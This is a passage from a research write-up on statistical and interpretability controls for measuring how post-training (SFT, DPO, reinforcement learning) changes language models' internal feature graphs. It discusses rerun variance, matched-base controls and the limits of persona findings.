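With four runs, p can't be lower than 1/5, however far away the base is. Reaching the usual 5 percent level takes at least 19 runs, all of them outside the band. Chen, Le and colleagues later trained 20 SFT runs, and all 20 were outside the band, which gives p = 1/21, or about 4.8 percent. The argument is only approximate, because it treats the base model as just another run, although every run starts from it.

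Comparing two methods directly requires fewer runs. At 29 steps, all four SFT models were further from the base than any of the four DPO models. There are 70 ways to divide eight models into two groups of four, and only two of them separate the models completely by distance, so the probability of complete separation by chance is 2/70, or about 3 percent. But the learning rate for SFT was ten times as high as for DPO, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective any better than Shi and colleagues' experiment does.

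### A signature that was already in the base model

Some researchers examine only the trained model and attribute what they find to its training. The remedy is to use a *matched-base control*, taking the same measurement on the base model with the same dictionary and text, and to attribute only the difference to training.

In the Qwen3-1.7B base graph, the most strongly connected 1 percent of active latents at layer 22 receive 42.7 percent of the total weight, much more than chance would produce. After GRPO, the graph is about equally concentrated and has nearly all of the same central latents. The concentration was therefore present before reinforcement learning, but someone who measured only the GRPO model could report it as a signature of that training. Similar controls showed that several other supposed effects of training were properties of the base model or of the dictionary.

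Chen, Le and colleagues also examined Tulu 3, a public series of models trained from Llama-3.1-8B in the same order of stages as OLMo-3. SFT moved the graph by 0.33 and DPO by a further 0.20. The last stage moved it by 0.04 with one reinforcement learning algorithm and by 0.09 with another, and the two resulting models were 0.10 apart. These small last-stage changes fit the finding that RLVR added little in OLMo-3. However, Tulu 3 has only one public model for each stage and algorithm, so there is no proper rerun band.

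### What the moved edges mean

The rerun experiments used much lighter training than a commercial assistant receives. The SFT runs used 900 examples of function calls and changed only 0.37 percent of the model's parameters. Minder and colleagues showed that training on narrow datasets like this one leaves unusually strong traces, so the clear SFT result may not hold for training on a broad mixture of conversations. Heavier reinforcement learning might also leave a mark that this light version did not.

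Most of the edges that SFT removed led to a single latent for numbers, whitespace and markup, which accounted for 63 percent of the lost weight. The largest reproducible change in the graph therefore mostly involved formatting and boilerplate and had little to do with character.

A displaced graph also doesn't show that the model computes its answers in a new way. Disrupting the layer-14 latents specific to the SFT graph changed the SFT model's output 12 times as much, on average, as disrupting random latents that were active equally often. But if SFT had created a new mechanism, these latents should have become more important after training, relative to those specific to the base graph. In two of the three versions of the test they became less important, and the third version failed a quality check. The researchers therefore claim a reproducible change in structure but not a new mechanism.

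### Which earlier findings lack this control?

Chen, Le and colleagues know of no study that examines how reinforcement learning changes a model's internals and compares the change with the variation between training runs. They name Shi and colleagues' work and Sinha and colleagues' comparison of six alignment methods as the closest to their own. Most persona research also lacks a comparison between training runs. The drop in evil and sycophancy at DPO comes from one OLMo-3 model per stage, the 134 chat-only latents come from one chat version of Gemma 2 2B, and each system card describes a single training run.

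Some studies have other useful controls. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained their crosscoder five times, which shows how much the crosscoder varies between runs but not how much the models would vary if they were retrained. *Delta-Crosscoder* found no differences between identical copies of a model, but two separately trained copies would not be identical. The evidence on emergent misalignment is stronger on this point, because several teams found closely related directions in models trained on different datasets.

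The missing control matters much less for claims that base and chat models are similar. Differences between training runs make models less alike, so they can't explain the cosine of 0.93 between the first persona components of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 27B. The control matters more for claims about what post-training added, especially if they depend on a particular latent. In one study that Chen, Le and colleagues cite, the latent with the strongest effect ranked first in only one of five runs with different seeds.

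Outsiders can repeat OLMo-3's post-training because its data and training recipe are public, but they can't repeat Google's post-training of Gemma. Running DPO several times from the published SFT model, then steering each resulting model with the same base vectors, would show whether evil and sycophancy reliably weaken at that stage.
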